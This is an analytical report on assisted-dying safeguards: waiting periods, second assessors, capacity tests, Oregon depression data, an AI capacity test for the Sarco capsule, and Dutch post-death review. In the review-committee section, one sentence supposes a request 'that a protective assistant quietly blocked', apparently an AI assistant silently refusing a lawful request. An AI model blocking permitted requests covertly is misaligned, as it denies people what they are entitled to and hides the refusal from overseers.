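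In October 2026, the Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, used the withdrawal figures to argue for bringing back the ten-day wait. Between November 2018 and the end of 2019, when the wait was compulsory, there were 263 withdrawals and 5,389 assisted deaths, or 4.9 withdrawals for every 100 deaths. In 2024 the rate was 4.2. The newspaper inferred that some people who would once have reconsidered were now going ahead.

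Magennis and Carlson of MAiD in Canada repeated the calculation for 2020 in *The Globe and Mail's MAiD Math Doesn't Add Up* (2026). They found only 3.1 withdrawals for every 100 deaths that year, when the ten-day rule was still in force. Measured from 2020, withdrawals became more common after Parliament removed the rule. Magennis and Carlson support the law, but they didn't claim that their version proved anything either. A useful comparison would count how many people with a foreseeable death withdrew after approval, but the federal reports do not give that figure.

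The argument in Canada is also about how practitioners use the time they have. Madeline Li and Gary Rodin, two doctors who helped implement the law, wrote in the New York Times in October 2026 that practitioners pay too little attention to patients' suffering and the alternatives. In reply, 53 practitioners signed an open letter (*We implement Canada's Assisted Dying Law*, MAiD in Canada, Carlson and Magennis, 2026) that described the system as well regulated and its critics' picture of it as misleading. If Li and Rodin are right, ten more days of waiting would do little good unless somebody used them to talk to the patient.

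### Choosing death early to avoid losing the choice

Until 2021, Canadian patients also had to confirm their consent immediately before the assisted death. Patients who lost capacity after approval could no longer have an assisted death, even if they had asked for months and completed every other step. Many knew this and made their plans accordingly.

The best-known case was Audrey Parker, a Nova Scotia woman whose cancer had spread to her brain. She said publicly that she would have liked to live until Christmas, but she chose to die on 1 November 2018 because she feared losing capacity if she waited. The nurses Pesut and colleagues interviewed said their biggest concern about the waiting period and final consent was that patients were dying too early for this reason. A companion paper, *Health care providers’ ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* (2022), reports that the 30 practitioners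 in the study by Variath and colleagues made the same point.

Some patients endured avoidable pain because they refused pain relief, or took too little, for fear that drowsiness would make them ineligible for an assisted death. Families asked nurses whether they should withhold it. One co-ordinator told Variath and colleagues about a nursing team that had stopped a patient's long-acting pain medication, although in the co-ordinator's view it did not affect capacity. Practitioners sometimes had to treat patients to make them lucid enough to consent to die. One nurse told Pesut and colleagues about a woman who had a stroke half an hour before the appointed time, and whose family begged her to wake up and say yes.

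A rule meant to prevent premature deaths was therefore causing some. The waiting period was only partly responsible, since the final consent rule would have made patients fear losing capacity even without it. But the wait gave them ten more days in which they could lose capacity, so patients whose minds were failing had to begin earlier. The 2021 law dealt with both problems for people whose death is foreseeable. They can now agree on a date in writing, and a practitioner may go ahead on that date even if the patient has lost capacity, as long as the patient does not resist.

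Nurses told Pesut and colleagues about practitioners who regularly waived the waiting period under the old rules, and about others who went ahead when the patient's ability to give final consent had become doubtful. Most of these nurses thought the practitioners had acted ethically. But once practitioners see a safeguard as cruel and work around it, it no longer protects patients who really are confused.

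None of these studies can show how many people died early. Variath and colleagues recruited only practitioners who had seen an approved patient lose capacity, and nurses and doctors know patients' motives only second-hand. Oczkowski, Crawshaw and colleagues (2021), in *How can we improve the experiences of patients and families*, spoke to 21 patients and 17 relatives. One patient called the ten-day wait a punishment. Another described going up and down "like an elevator" while wondering whether the decision was right, but had also stopped being afraid. Relatives used the time to come to terms with the decision. Assessors had already approved all 21 patients, so the study missed people who had dropped out earlier.

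### How often wishes change

In "Will to live in the terminally ill" (1999), the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. The average change between ratings was under ten points, even over a month. But most patients had at least one large swing. Each patient's largest change averaged 33 points within 12 hours and 49 points within a week. Anxiety, depression, breathlessness and general well-being best predicted the ratings, and their relative importance changed as death approached.

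These swings are a strong reason not to act on what a patient says on a single afternoon, but a weaker reason for any particular length of wait. The study measured the largest change in each period, which tends to grow with every extra rating even if the patient's underlying outlook stays the same. A person's will to live can also dip without the person asking for help to die.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Diane Fairclough and Linda Emanuel came closer to the question in a study of 988 terminally ill Americans, published in 2000. About 11% of the patients had seriously considered euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. At a second interview two to six months later, half of those patients no longer did, but a nearly equal number of others had started to, so the overall level of interest stayed about the same. Patients with symptoms of depression or breathlessness were more likely to have started.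 However, the researchers were asking about serious thoughts, and very few patients acted on them. Of the 256 patients who had died by the time of the follow-up, only one had died by euthanasia or assisted suicide.

Linda Ganzini and colleagues collected the outcomes of 165 actual requests in a survey of Oregon doctors, also published in 2000. In 68 cases, the doctor had taken a substantial step in response, such as improving pain control, referring the patient to a hospice or trying an antidepressant. Of those patients, 46% changed their minds, compared with 15% of the others. Doctors chose which patients to help in this way, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But the gap is large, and it suggests that what happens during a delay matters more than its length.

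In *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death* (2026), Charlotte Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist in Britain with three decades of experience, wrote that all of her many patients who initially wanted their lives to end stopped wanting to hasten death once they had appropriate support. She also cited a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients, in which 47% of those with major depression strongly desired a hastened death, compared with 12% of the rest. Her own patients had come to a psychiatrist, often with suicidal thoughts, so they were more likely than most people who request assisted dying to have a treatable reason for wanting to die. A 15-day wait would have been too short for many of them, because antidepressants usually take several weeks to work.

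Ganzini and Spielvogel were describing different moments, which is why Ganzini's figures seem to conflict with Spielvogel's remark that minds hardly ever change. Ganzini's doctors included any patient who had asked them for a prescription, and some of those patients were probably raising the subject for the first time. Spielvogel was describing people who had found a willing doctor and made a formal request, and many of those who were unsure would have dropped out before then. A waiting period that starts at the first conversation would therefore catch more changes of mind than one that starts after approval. It would also delay settled patients less, because the assessments could take place while it ran.

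### Why handgun waiting periods are different

The best statistical evidence that a short delay can save lives comes from US states that make people wait a few days before collecting a handgun. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) used changes in these laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7–11%, depending on the statistical model, and gun homicides by about 17%. Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018) put the reduction in gun suicides at 2–5%, and found no significant rise in suicides by other means and no clear effect on homicides.

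These percentages cover everyone in a state, including people who already owned a gun, whom the delay could not affect. The effect must have been much larger among people who would have bought a gun during a crisis. Most people who survive a crisis do not later die by suicide. A review by David Owens and colleagues (2002) found that after non-fatal self-harm, between 0.5% and 2% of people died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5% within nine years.

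The lives saved by handgun waiting periods are weak evidence that a few days' wait would save a similar number of people who ask for an assisted death. A suicidal crisis, which calls for immediate help rather than a procedure, usually passes quickly, and someone who gets through it may live for decades. A patient who has a few weeks to live and has asked two doctors for an assisted death has usually been thinking about it for a long time, and the delay can use up much of the life that remains. The handgun laws also place very little burden on buyers, who can still buy the gun a few days later, while a patient may well be unable to ask by then.

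### An illustrative calculation

In a simple model of how these considerations trade off, 100 eligible people request an assisted death. Five are unsettled and, given time, would change their minds at a rate of 0.10 a day. The other 95 are settled. Everyone dies or loses capacity at a rate of 0.025 a day. These numbers are invented, although the last one implies that about 30% of patients would lose the choice in 14 days, which is close to Spielvogel's figure.

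After a wait of *t* days, the number of unsettled people who would have changed their minds is

5 × (1 − *e*^(−0.10*t*)),

and the number of settled people who have died or lost capacity is

95 × (1 − *e*^(−0.025*t*)).

| Wait | Mistakes caught | Settled people who lose the choice | Unsettled share of those still asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.1% |
| 7 days | 2.5 | 15.3 | 2.5% |
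| 15 days | 3.9 | 29.7 | 1.2% |

The last column shows that requesters who persist are more likely to be settled. One in 20 requesters is unsettled before any wait, compared with about one in 80 of those still asking after 15 days.

Compared with a two-day wait, a 15-day wait prevents about three more mistakes, but about 25 more settled people lose their choice. The longer wait is therefore worthwhile only if a mistaken death (*A*) is more than about eight times as bad as a lost choice (*R*). The first formula slightly overstates the benefit of the longer wait, because it counts unsettled people who die of their illness before they would have changed their minds. Counting only those who live long enough to reconsider raises the figure to about ten.

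Many people would accept eight or ten lost choices for each mistaken death prevented. A mistaken death takes away the rest of a life the person would have wanted, while a lost choice usually means dying of the illness instead, sometimes badly. But the average over 15 days doesn't show how the trade-off worsens during the wait. At the start, about five settled people lose their choice for each additional mistake caught. By the 15th day, about 15 do, because most of the unsettled people have already changed their minds and the others keep getting sicker. In this model, the best wait is about a week for someone who thinks a mistaken death is eight times as bad as a lost choice, and about 19 days for someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad.

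An exemption like Oregon's greatly changes the result. Suppose doctors correctly identify two-thirds of the people who would die or lose capacity within 15 days and let them skip the wait. About ten settled people then lose their choice because of the wait, instead of 30. The wait prevents about 3.1 mistakes instead of 3.9, because some unsettled people skip it too. It is now better than a two-day wait for everyone if a mistaken death is at least about two and a half times as bad as a lost choice. This depends on doctors predicting well, and the Canadian practitioners told Variath and colleagues that loss of capacity was often hard to foresee.

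Under this model, it might also be reasonable for Canada to have no wait for one group and a 90-day wait for the other. If people who are not dying lose the choice at a rate of only 0.0005 a day, a 90-day wait catches practically all five mistakes, while about four settled people lose their choice. But the calculation leaves out the suffering of the 91 or so settled people who complete the wait and have to live for three more months with a condition they find intolerable. It also leaves out anyone who, like Audrey Parker, dies earlier than they want to because they are afraid of losing the choice.

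The result depends most on how many people are unsettled. If one in 100 is, instead of five, a mistaken death has to be about 44 times as bad as a lost choice to justify a 15-day wait over a two-day wait. If 20 in 100 are, the threshold is less than twice as bad. Spielvogel's experience suggests one in 100, and Ganzini's survey suggests at least 20, depending on when the count starts. Health authorities could narrow the range by recording the date of every first request and every withdrawal, and the patient's reason for withdrawing.

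## Second opinions and capacity checks

A waiting period helps people whose wish to die would have faded on its own. It does much less for someone whose depression will last for months, or whose son will still be pressuring them in two weeks. Somebody has to examine patients to find these cases, and most assisted-dying laws require two doctors to do it.

### What a second assessor adds

Suppose each doctor misses 20% of the patients whose decision-making capacity is impaired. If the doctors' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In practice their errors will probably overlap. If *q* is each doctor's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss is

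*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

With a correlation of 0.5, both doctors miss 12% of impaired patients, three times as many as with independent errors.

A second check also stops some people who should get through. If each doctor wrongly rejects 5% of sound requests and both must approve, about 10% of sound requests fail (1 − 0.95²). This figure also falls if the doctors' errors are correlated, because they then tend to reject the same people.

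| | One assessor | Two, independent errors | Two, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired patients approved | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Sound requests refused | 5% | 9.8% | 7.4% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 50 of them from impaired patients, adding an independent second doctor prevents eight mistaken approvals and causes about 45 mistaken refusals. Adding a doctor whose errors are correlated at 0.5 with the first doctor's prevents four and causes about 23. The correlation roughly halves both effects, so there are still between five and six mistaken refusals for each mistaken approval prevented. If the correlation is perfect, the second opinion changes no decisions and only adds an appointment.

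An independent second doctor prevents some mistaken approvals but also causes some mistaken refusals. The ratio of refusals caused to approvals prevented depends heavily on how many patients are impaired. It is only slightly above one to one if 200 in 1,000 are impaired, and about 30 to one if ten in 1,000 are.

Many refused patients can try again elsewhere. If every patient the first pair of doctors rejects sees a new pair, and all four doctors err independently, mistaken refusals fall from about 10% to 1%, but mistaken approvals rise from 4% to nearly 8%. A right to another opinion, such as Jersey's, therefore protects sound requests well, but it also gives impaired patients another chance to be approved.

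A second doctor's independence has to mean more than having no ties to the first, because two strangers can still make the same mistake. They can read the same incomplete notes, visit when the same medication is making the patient drowsy, or have the same gap in their training. *Physician-assisted suicide*, an older literature review for British doctors, cites evidence that GPs recognised only 39% of depressed patients in their practices, even after training on depression. Cancer specialists recognised only 13% of their severely depressed patients. These figures come from ordinary care, so a doctor who is specifically checking capacity should do better. But if two GPs each missed depression 61% of the time, both would miss it in 37% of depressed patients even if their errors were independent.

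### The Dutch consultants

A Dutch doctor who intends to carry out euthanasia must first consult an independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion on whether the request meets the legal criteria. The Royal Dutch Medical Association (KNMG) began training doctors for this role in Amsterdam in 1997 and later extended the programme, called SCEN, to the whole country. According to *Complexities in consultations in case of euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide*, consultants take a three-day course and are expected to meet colleagues three times a year to discuss their work. *Euthanasia in Dementia* reports that they must also complete at least 20 consultations every five years to stay certified.

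Under the association's current guideline, KNMG (2023), the doctor must request an independent consultant through a central telephone service and may not approach one directly. A consultant is not independent if they work with the doctor, have a personal, financial or hierarchical relationship with the doctor, or have recently treated the patient. Two doctors who regularly act as a pair may not be independent either. The consultant normally spends at least part of the visit alone with the patient, so that relatives cannot influence the answers. Consultants must also keep their own views on religion, the value of life and what makes a good death out of the conversation.

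These rules do more to prevent bias from loyalty than to stop the consultant and the doctor from making the same mistake. The consultant talks to the doctor and studies the medical file before meeting the patient, and may pick up the doctor's mistakes along with the facts. Yet a consultant who skipped the file could miss a history of depression. One compromise would be for the consultant to read the records, see the patient, and write down a provisional view before hearing the doctor's conclusion.

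In *25 jaar SCEN-artsen spiegelen*, a presentation on 25 years of the SCEN programme, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and Pasman (2022) reported an early comparison of trained and untrained consultants. Trained consultants met at least six of seven quality criteria in 89% of cases, compared with 48% for untrained consultants. The criteria included not knowing the patient beforehand, talking to the patient and discussing alternatives. Meeting them is good practice, but it doesn't prove that the consultant's verdict was right.

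In 2022, consultants advised in 9% of cases that the request did not meet the criteria, or did not meet them yet. The share was 8% for both cancer and psychiatric conditions, 15% for dementia and 37% for people with no serious illness. Pasman and Onwuteaka-Philipsen report these figures in *De kerngetallen uit de spiegelinformatie van SCEN 2022*, using a survey that 58% of consultants answered. They estimate that there were about 10,350 consultations that year.

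Negative verdicts were much more common in 2004, at 22%. Doctors may now prepare requests better and drop weak ones before calling a consultant, or consultants may have become more lenient, and the totals fit either explanation.

Most negative verdicts have had little to do with the quality of the choice. Brinkman-Stoppelenburg, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *SCEN-artsen en de zorgvuldigheidseisen*, analysed 1,631 requests from 2006 to 2011. Consultants found that 20% did not meet the due care criteria, and they could give more than one reason. They judged that the suffering was not unbearable in 70% of these cases and that the request was not well considered in 30%, and they doubted that it was voluntary in 6%. They therefore questioned whether the request was well considered in about 6% of all cases, and whether it was voluntary in about 1%.

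The study also found that a consultant's sex, specialism, experience and extra training made no clear difference to the verdict, and that older consultants were only slightly more likely to approve. This is reassuring for a patient who worries about being assigned a strict consultant, but it is weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct, because consultants who all overlooked the same problem would also agree.

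The consultant's advice does not bind the doctor, who may go ahead after a negative opinion but must be able to justify it. The calculation for two required approvals therefore doesn't fully apply. If the doctor disregards the consultant, the error rate is the same as for a single assessor. It would be higher if the doctor kept consulting until somebody agreed. When one approval out of two is enough, 36% of impaired patients are approved, compared with 20% for one assessor.

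### Disagreement in psychiatric cases

The hardest Dutch cases involve patients whose suffering is mainly psychiatric. *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016) covers 66 case summaries that the regional review committees published for 2011 to 2014. Most of the patients had been ill for more than ten years, and about half had attempted suicide.

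Doctors disagreed in 16 of the 66 cases. Eight of these involved disagreement about the patient's competence, and 13 about whether any reasonable treatment remained. In most of the 16, the euthanasia went ahead with the disagreement unresolved. In eight cases, a consulting psychiatrist thought the request failed the legal criteria while a consultant from general practice thought it met them. The doctor who carried out the euthanasia was also a psychiatrist in seven of those eight, so this pattern does not show that generalists were overruling specialists.

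In another seven of the 66 cases, no independent psychiatrist gave an opinion. In five of those seven, the doctor who performed the euthanasia was not a psychiatrist, though in four of the five, clinicians already treating the patient provided psychiatric input.

Some disagreement is a good sign, since consultants who never disagreed would add nothing. But it protects patients only if it can change the outcome. Because the study included only requests that ended in euthanasia, the 16 cases cannot show how often a consultant's disagreement stops a request.

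Kim and colleagues also found that 21 of the patients had been refused euthanasia at some point. Three of them later persuaded the doctor who had refused, and 18 found a new one, usually at a mobile clinic set up for patients whose own doctors had declined. Some of the original refusals were probably mistaken, and those patients would have had no remedy if they couldn't ask again. But an impaired patient who keeps asking could eventually find two doctors who both miss the impairment.

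The rules are stricter now. According to *Case report*, an account of one Dutch psychiatric patient's euthanasia and organ donation, a psychiatrist with expertise in the patient's particular condition must give an opinion. Van Veen, Weerheim and colleagues (2019) reviewed 35 later cases in *Euthanasia of Dutch psychiatric patients in 2015-2017* and reported that doctors had considered every patient competent, which is to be expected because these were again all granted requests.

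### What a capacity test examines

Most modern laws judge capacity by a functional test, which examines how the person reaches the decision. Judging by diagnosis would automatically fail anyone with schizophrenia or dementia, and judging by outcome would fail anyone who made a terrible choice. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, for example, tests much the same abilities as Jersey's law and adds that making an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity.

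Using or weighing the relevant information is usually the hardest of these abilities to judge. A depressed patient may be able to repeat everything her doctor said about hospice care and remember it the next day. But if she is certain that no treatment could help her because she deserves to suffer, she cannot apply what she knows to her own case, and the test should detect this. A patient who understands that a hospice would probably control her pain, but still does not want to spend her last weeks there, simply has different priorities from her doctor.

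Legislators still have to decide what a person must understand. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked Parliament to settle this in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025), its briefing on the failed bill for England and Wales. It supported an amendment listing the minimum information, including the certainty of the prognosis, what palliative care could offer, the possible complications of an assisted death, and the right to change one's mind at any time. Such a list makes the test more consistent, but each item is one more thing that an exhausted patient can get wrong. The Law Society also pointed out that assessors must take all practicable steps to help people make a decision, and that it was unclear when such help might amount to pressure.

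Wilson Jones, the British end-of-life psychiatrist, thought the bill's test was far too weak. She wrote that assessors would not have to ask why a person wanted to die, and that a doctor only a year out of medical school could carry out either assessment. In her experience, senior clinicians often find that a patient lacks capacity after a junior doctor has found the opposite. People tend to request a second opinion when they have doubts, so reversals are probably more common in her work than they would be among all applicants. Her point about motive is harder to answer, because an assessor who doesn't know why a patient wants to die can hardly tell whether the patient is weighing the facts or acting on a delusion.

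Assessors' reasoning can be hard to trace. *Capacity assessment for euthanasia in dementia*, a study of 60 Dutch case reports, found that doctors rarely set out explicit criteria. Their judgments of capacity were also influenced by other factors, including the patient's personality, how consistent the request was and whether there was a written advance directive. A consistent request is reasonable evidence of a settled wish, but personality is a less obvious guide, because a forceful patient may seem more capable than a shy one who understands just as much.

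### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock applied something like Feinberg's sliding standard to capacity. They argued that any standard has to balance respect for a patient's choices against protection from their consequences, and that the right balance depends on the risk. A patient might need only modest decision-making ability to accept a safe, effective treatment for a fatal infection, but much more to refuse it.

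It follows that the same patient could be competent to consent but not to refuse. Buchanan and Brock accepted this. They thought that a finding of competence settles who should make a particular decision, and that it makes sense to let people decide for themselves more readily when little can go wrong.

Critics reply that someone who understands a question well enough to answer yes must understand it well enough to answer no. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert argued in "The Inadequacy of Incompetence" (1990) that doctors should judge a patient's ability to decide separately from the rationality of the decision. A competent patient can still make a seriously irrational choice. A doctor who thinks this irrationality justifies overruling the patient should defend the override on that ground and not declare the patient incompetent.

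A small invented example shows how a rising standard can turn into a verdict on the choice. Score ability from 0 to 100, and let the required score be

50 + 0.5 × *H*,

where *H* is how harmful the assessor thinks the choice would be, also from 0 to 100. A dying patient scores 80. One assessor thinks that losing her last three weeks would be a small harm and sets *H* at 20, so she needs 60 and passes. Another believes that every day of life is precious and sets *H* at 90, so she needs 95 and fails. She gave both assessors the same answers. If their reports state only that she had or lacked sufficient capacity, nobody reading them would know that the assessors disagreed about the value of three weeks of life.

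The second assessor may believe that this is soft paternalism. But the patient cannot change the result by showing better understanding unless it is nearly perfect. If the assessor's formula gave even more weight to harm, the required score could exceed 100, and then nobody would pass.

A better way to take the stakes into account is to demand more evidence of ability without demanding more ability. An assessor can visit twice, at different times of day, ask the patient to explain her reasons in her own words, and check her account against her records. A clear-headed patient can pass all these checks, however serious the choice. If legislators also want a higher standard of ability, they can set it publicly, at a level ordinary adults can reach, so that it doesn't vary with each assessor's beliefs about death.

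John Peteet, who co-wrote the Dutch psychiatric study, has argued for going beyond the usual American criteria for capacity, which are mainly cognitive. According to Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying*, he thinks emotional elements also matter for full capacity in these cases. Considering these elements could help assessors notice hopelessness that a purely intellectual test would miss. It also makes it easier for assessors to present their disapproval as a finding of incapacity, unless they can say which emotion is distorting the patient's judgment and how.

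### Depression among Oregon patients

Oregon's law requires both doctors to judge that the patient is capable. They need to refer her to a psychologist or psychiatrist only if they are concerned that a disorder such as depression may be impairing her judgment. If they refer her, she can have a prescription only if the specialist finds no such impairment.

To see how well this works, Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008) interviewed 58 people for *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians’ aid in dying*. Most were terminally ill, and all had asked a doctor for an assisted death or contacted an organisation that helps people obtain one. The researchers used a standard questionnaire and a structured diagnostic interview. A second researcher listened to recordings of the interviews without knowing who had requested an assisted death, since that knowledge might have influenced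 the diagnosis.

Fifteen of the 58 people met the criteria for depression. By the end of the study 42 had died, and 18 of them had received a prescription. Three of those 18 had met the criteria for depression, and all three died under the law within two months of the interview. No mental health professional had evaluated any of them before the study.

The details of the three cases make it hard to say how many were mistakes. One man scored as depressed on the questionnaire but not in the diagnostic interview. A woman diagnosed as depressed in the interview said she had "trouble with the entire concept of hope", but reported that low mood had played no part in her decision. Another woman said depression had somewhat influenced her decision. She received treatment, a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had lifted, and she still went ahead.

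Three out of 18 is about 17%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Only 28% of the eligible people the organisation notified took part, and depressed people may have been more or less willing to take part than others.

Doctors refer very few patients. The Oregon Health Authority reported that in 2025 doctors referred two patients who qualified under the law, compared with 400 deaths that year. There were four referrals in 2024, and 83 among the 3,691 people who have died under the law since 1998. These figures leave out patients who never qualified because a specialist found them impaired, so the real number must be somewhat higher.

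If one in six of the 400 people who died in 2025 had been depressed, that would be about 67 people. If depression impaired the judgment of only one in ten of them, that would be about seven people, more than three times the number of recorded referrals. Doctors also now have less time to get to know their patients. The median length of the relationship between patient and prescribing doctor was four weeks in 2025, down from nine weeks for 1998 to 2023.

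Defenders of the law can reply that the referral rule is meant for doubtful cases, so most patients should not need a referral. Both doctors have assessed every patient. Nearly all of those who died in 2025 were in hospice care, where staff might notice a serious change in mood. Sending everyone to a psychiatrist would delay people who have little time left and add a third chance of being wrongly refused. At the 5% error rate used earlier, requiring three approvals would turn away about 14% of sound requests.

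Some evidence also suggests that doctors act when they recognise depression. In an earlier survey that Ganzini and colleagues cite, Oregon doctors judged that 20% of 143 patients who had requested an assisted death were depressed, and none of the patients they judged depressed received a prescription.

This supports the rule only where doctors recognise depression. A doctor who overlooks it has no doubts and makes no referral. The three patients in the 2008 study suggest that this happens, and the low recognition rates in ordinary care make it more plausible. So the critics have the stronger case about the trigger for referral, even if compulsory psychiatric assessment would be a poor remedy.

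Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey of 321 Oregon psychiatrists in which only 6% were very confident that they could tell, in a single evaluation, whether a disorder was impairing a patient's judgment. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* surveyed 290 American forensic psychiatrists in 1997 about what the standard for competence should be. According to Ganzini and colleagues, 58% of them thought that major depression should automatically make a patient incompetent to choose assisted suicide, which would replace the functional test with a test by diagnosis.

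Ganzini and her colleagues took a partly similar position. They argued that because it is so hard to judge how depression affects a decision, assessors should give most weight to whether the patient has the disorder at all. This would make assessments more consistent, but it would also exclude depressed patients who can reason well about their illness. Their other proposal, screening everyone with a short questionnaire, is more promising because it takes little time, does not require a doctor to be worried already, and probably misses different patients from the ones a doctor misses in conversation. A high score could lead to a proper evaluation without deciding its result.

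### The Sarco capsule and AI assessors

Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner for assisted dying, invented the Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their own life without a doctor present. He told Euronews (2026) that AI should replace psychiatrists in judging mental capacity. TechSpot reported that people who passed his proposed test could use the capsule for the next 24 hours, after which they would have to take the test again.

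As far as the reports show, the test has not yet decided anyone's case. One person has used the capsule, a 64-year-old American woman who died in Switzerland in 2024. Gizmodo reported that a Dutch psychiatrist had evaluated her in the usual way, and Futurism reported that Nitschke said the AI part "wasn't working" at the time. Swiss authorities seized the capsule. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that Nitschke was developing a new model for couples that would include the test.

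Even an accurate capacity test could not do everything this plan requires. Software that interviews someone alone may be unable to detect that a relative has told them what to answer. Someone in a suicidal crisis may reason fluently for half an hour, and needs immediate help from other people rather than a test. A person could also pass in the morning and be in a very different state that night. The two assessors, waiting period and final check on the day in laws like Jersey's provide some protection against these errors. Under Nitschke's plan, one test would replace all of these safeguards, and the inventor of the capsule would also supply the test that controls access to it.

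Repeated attempts at a capacity check could be a serious problem too. If an impaired person had a 20% chance of passing each time and the results were independent, they would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A human assessor would probably remember the earlier failures, but software would need a reliable record of them.

*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) took up the ethical questions when psychiatrists were already discussing the wider use of AI in this field. A useful trial of a language model would give it recorded interviews that a panel of experienced assessors had already judged, without showing it their conclusions. The researchers would need to report how many impaired patients it judged capable and how many capable patients it judged impaired. They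 would also need to measure how far its errors overlapped with those of doctors, since a model trained on doctors' notes might miss the same patients. Two copies of one model would be even less useful as second opinions on each other.

A model with a moderate error rate could still help if it had no power to approve or refuse. It might flag that a patient had called herself a burden six times, or had described her prognosis differently from her records, and leave the doctor to ask her about it.

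## Prior approval, reporting and review after the death

Two doctors who assess the same patient can make the same mistake, so many laws have someone outside the case check their work. The checker can stop the death only if the check takes place beforehand.

Prior approval makes every patient wait, including the large majority whose requests are sound. A legislature can make review after the death thorough without delaying any patient.

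| Place | Outside check before the death | Outside check after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | None (the consultant only advises) | A regional committee judges every reported case |
| Belgium | None | A national commission judges every reported case |
| Spain | A regional commission must approve | The same commission checks the file |
| Victoria, Australia | The health department must issue a permit | A board reviews every case |
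| Colorado | None | The health department collects forms |
| England and Wales (failed bill) | A three-member panel must approve | A commissioner monitors and reports annually |

Reviewing a death afterwards is meant to protect later patients. Doctors who expect scrutiny have a reason to follow the rules, and those who read about a colleague's mistake can avoid repeating it. The files also give the public some evidence of how the law is working.

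Deterrence depends on the cases reaching the reviewers. Suppose that skipping a step saves a doctor an amount of trouble *B*. Let *r* be the probability that the case reaches the reviewers, *d* the probability that they then notice the omission, and *S* the cost to the doctor if they do. Review deters the doctor when

*rdS* > *B*.

The weak point is *r*, because the doctor usually writes the report. A doctor who skips a consultation can skip the report too. (Laws that make chatbot companies report on suicidal users have the same weakness.) *The legal relevance of a minor patient's wish to die* explains that in the Netherlands, failing to report is a crime even if the doctor did everything else correctly. However, prosecutors still have to find out about the case.

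### The Dutch review committees

After a death by euthanasia, a Dutch doctor notifies the municipal coroner, who sends a file to one of five regional committees. The file contains the doctor's account, the independent consultant's report and parts of the medical record. The committee, which includes a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, then judges the case.

The committees received 10,341 notifications in 2025, 3.8% more than in 2024, according to their annual report (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, *Jaarverslag 2025*). These cases made up 5.97% of all deaths in the Netherlands, the health ministry told parliament (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2026). Legally trained secretaries sort the files, and in 2025 they marked about 95% as raising no questions. Three committee members still judge each of these files online, without a meeting, and in 2025 members reclassified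 65 after reading them. Cases involving psychiatric illness, advanced dementia or a minor always go to a meeting.

Committees asked the doctor to answer questions in person in 23 cases and found that the doctor had broken the rules in seven of them, or about one in every 1,500 notifications. Five of the seven concerned how the doctor carried out the euthanasia. In the sixth, the doctor had been present when the consultant saw the patient. In the seventh, the doctor had not consulted an independent psychiatrist about a patient whose suffering was mainly psychiatric.

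The case about the consultant's visit shows how a review can help later patients. A patient with doubts may not voice them in front of the doctor who has agreed to help her. The committees published their judgment in an annual report, where they also explained why the consultant must see the patient alone for at least part of the visit. A doctor who reads this can correct the mistake before it affects another patient.

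Findings of fault go to the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate, but criminal punishment is very unlikely. Prosecutors first took a doctor to court under the 2002 law for ending the life of a woman with advanced dementia on the basis of her earlier written request. A committee had found fault, but a court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Supreme Court let the acquittal stand in 2020. For most doctors, *S* is probably the strain of the investigation.

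The committees see only requests that ended in euthanasia. Their chair writes in the foreword that refusals may be more common, but the committees have no figures on them. They can therefore discover mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. They would also have no file on a request that a protective assistant quietly blocked.

### Why most findings of fault are procedural

David Miller and Scott Kim (2017) studied 32 of the 33 Dutch cases from 2012 to 2016 in which a committee had found fault. They classed the rules on consultation and on carrying out the euthanasia as procedural, and classed those on the patient's request, suffering and alternatives as substantive. This report instead counts a check that the request is voluntary as a procedural safeguard. In 22 cases the doctor had broken only procedural rules. In the other ten the doctor had broken a substantive rule, most often the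 requirement that the patient have no reasonable alternative.

Even in those ten cases, the committees mainly criticised how the doctor had worked, for example with too much confidence or too little consultation. They seldom addressed whether the patient should have had euthanasia.

The small number of findings against doctors gives supporters of the law some evidence that misjudgments about patients are not widespread, but the committees are badly placed to find such misjudgments. They establish whether the doctor in fact informed the patient, consulted a colleague and carried out the euthanasia with proper medical care. But they ask only whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced about the request, the suffering and the alternatives. A committee can detect a skipped consultation because the doctor has no consultant's report to submit, but a doctor who failed to notice that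 a daughter was pressuring her mother will sincerely describe the request as voluntary.

If review committees notice procedural faults more often than serious misjudgments about the patient, their annual reports could make misjudgments look comparatively rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 reported cases include 100 with a procedural fault and another 100 with a serious misjudgment. If the committees notice half of the procedural faults but only 2% of the misjudgments, they will report 50 procedural faults and two misjudgments. Readers might conclude that misjudgments were 25 times rarer, when the two were equally common.

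Miller and Kim's result could therefore mean that doctors judge patients well, or that they judge some of them badly in ways that don't appear in the file. To find out which, researchers could take a random sample of cases and have a separate team interview relatives and nurses and read the full medical records. Enforcing the procedural rules is still worthwhile, because the consultant sees the patient while she is alive and can notice things that no committee could.

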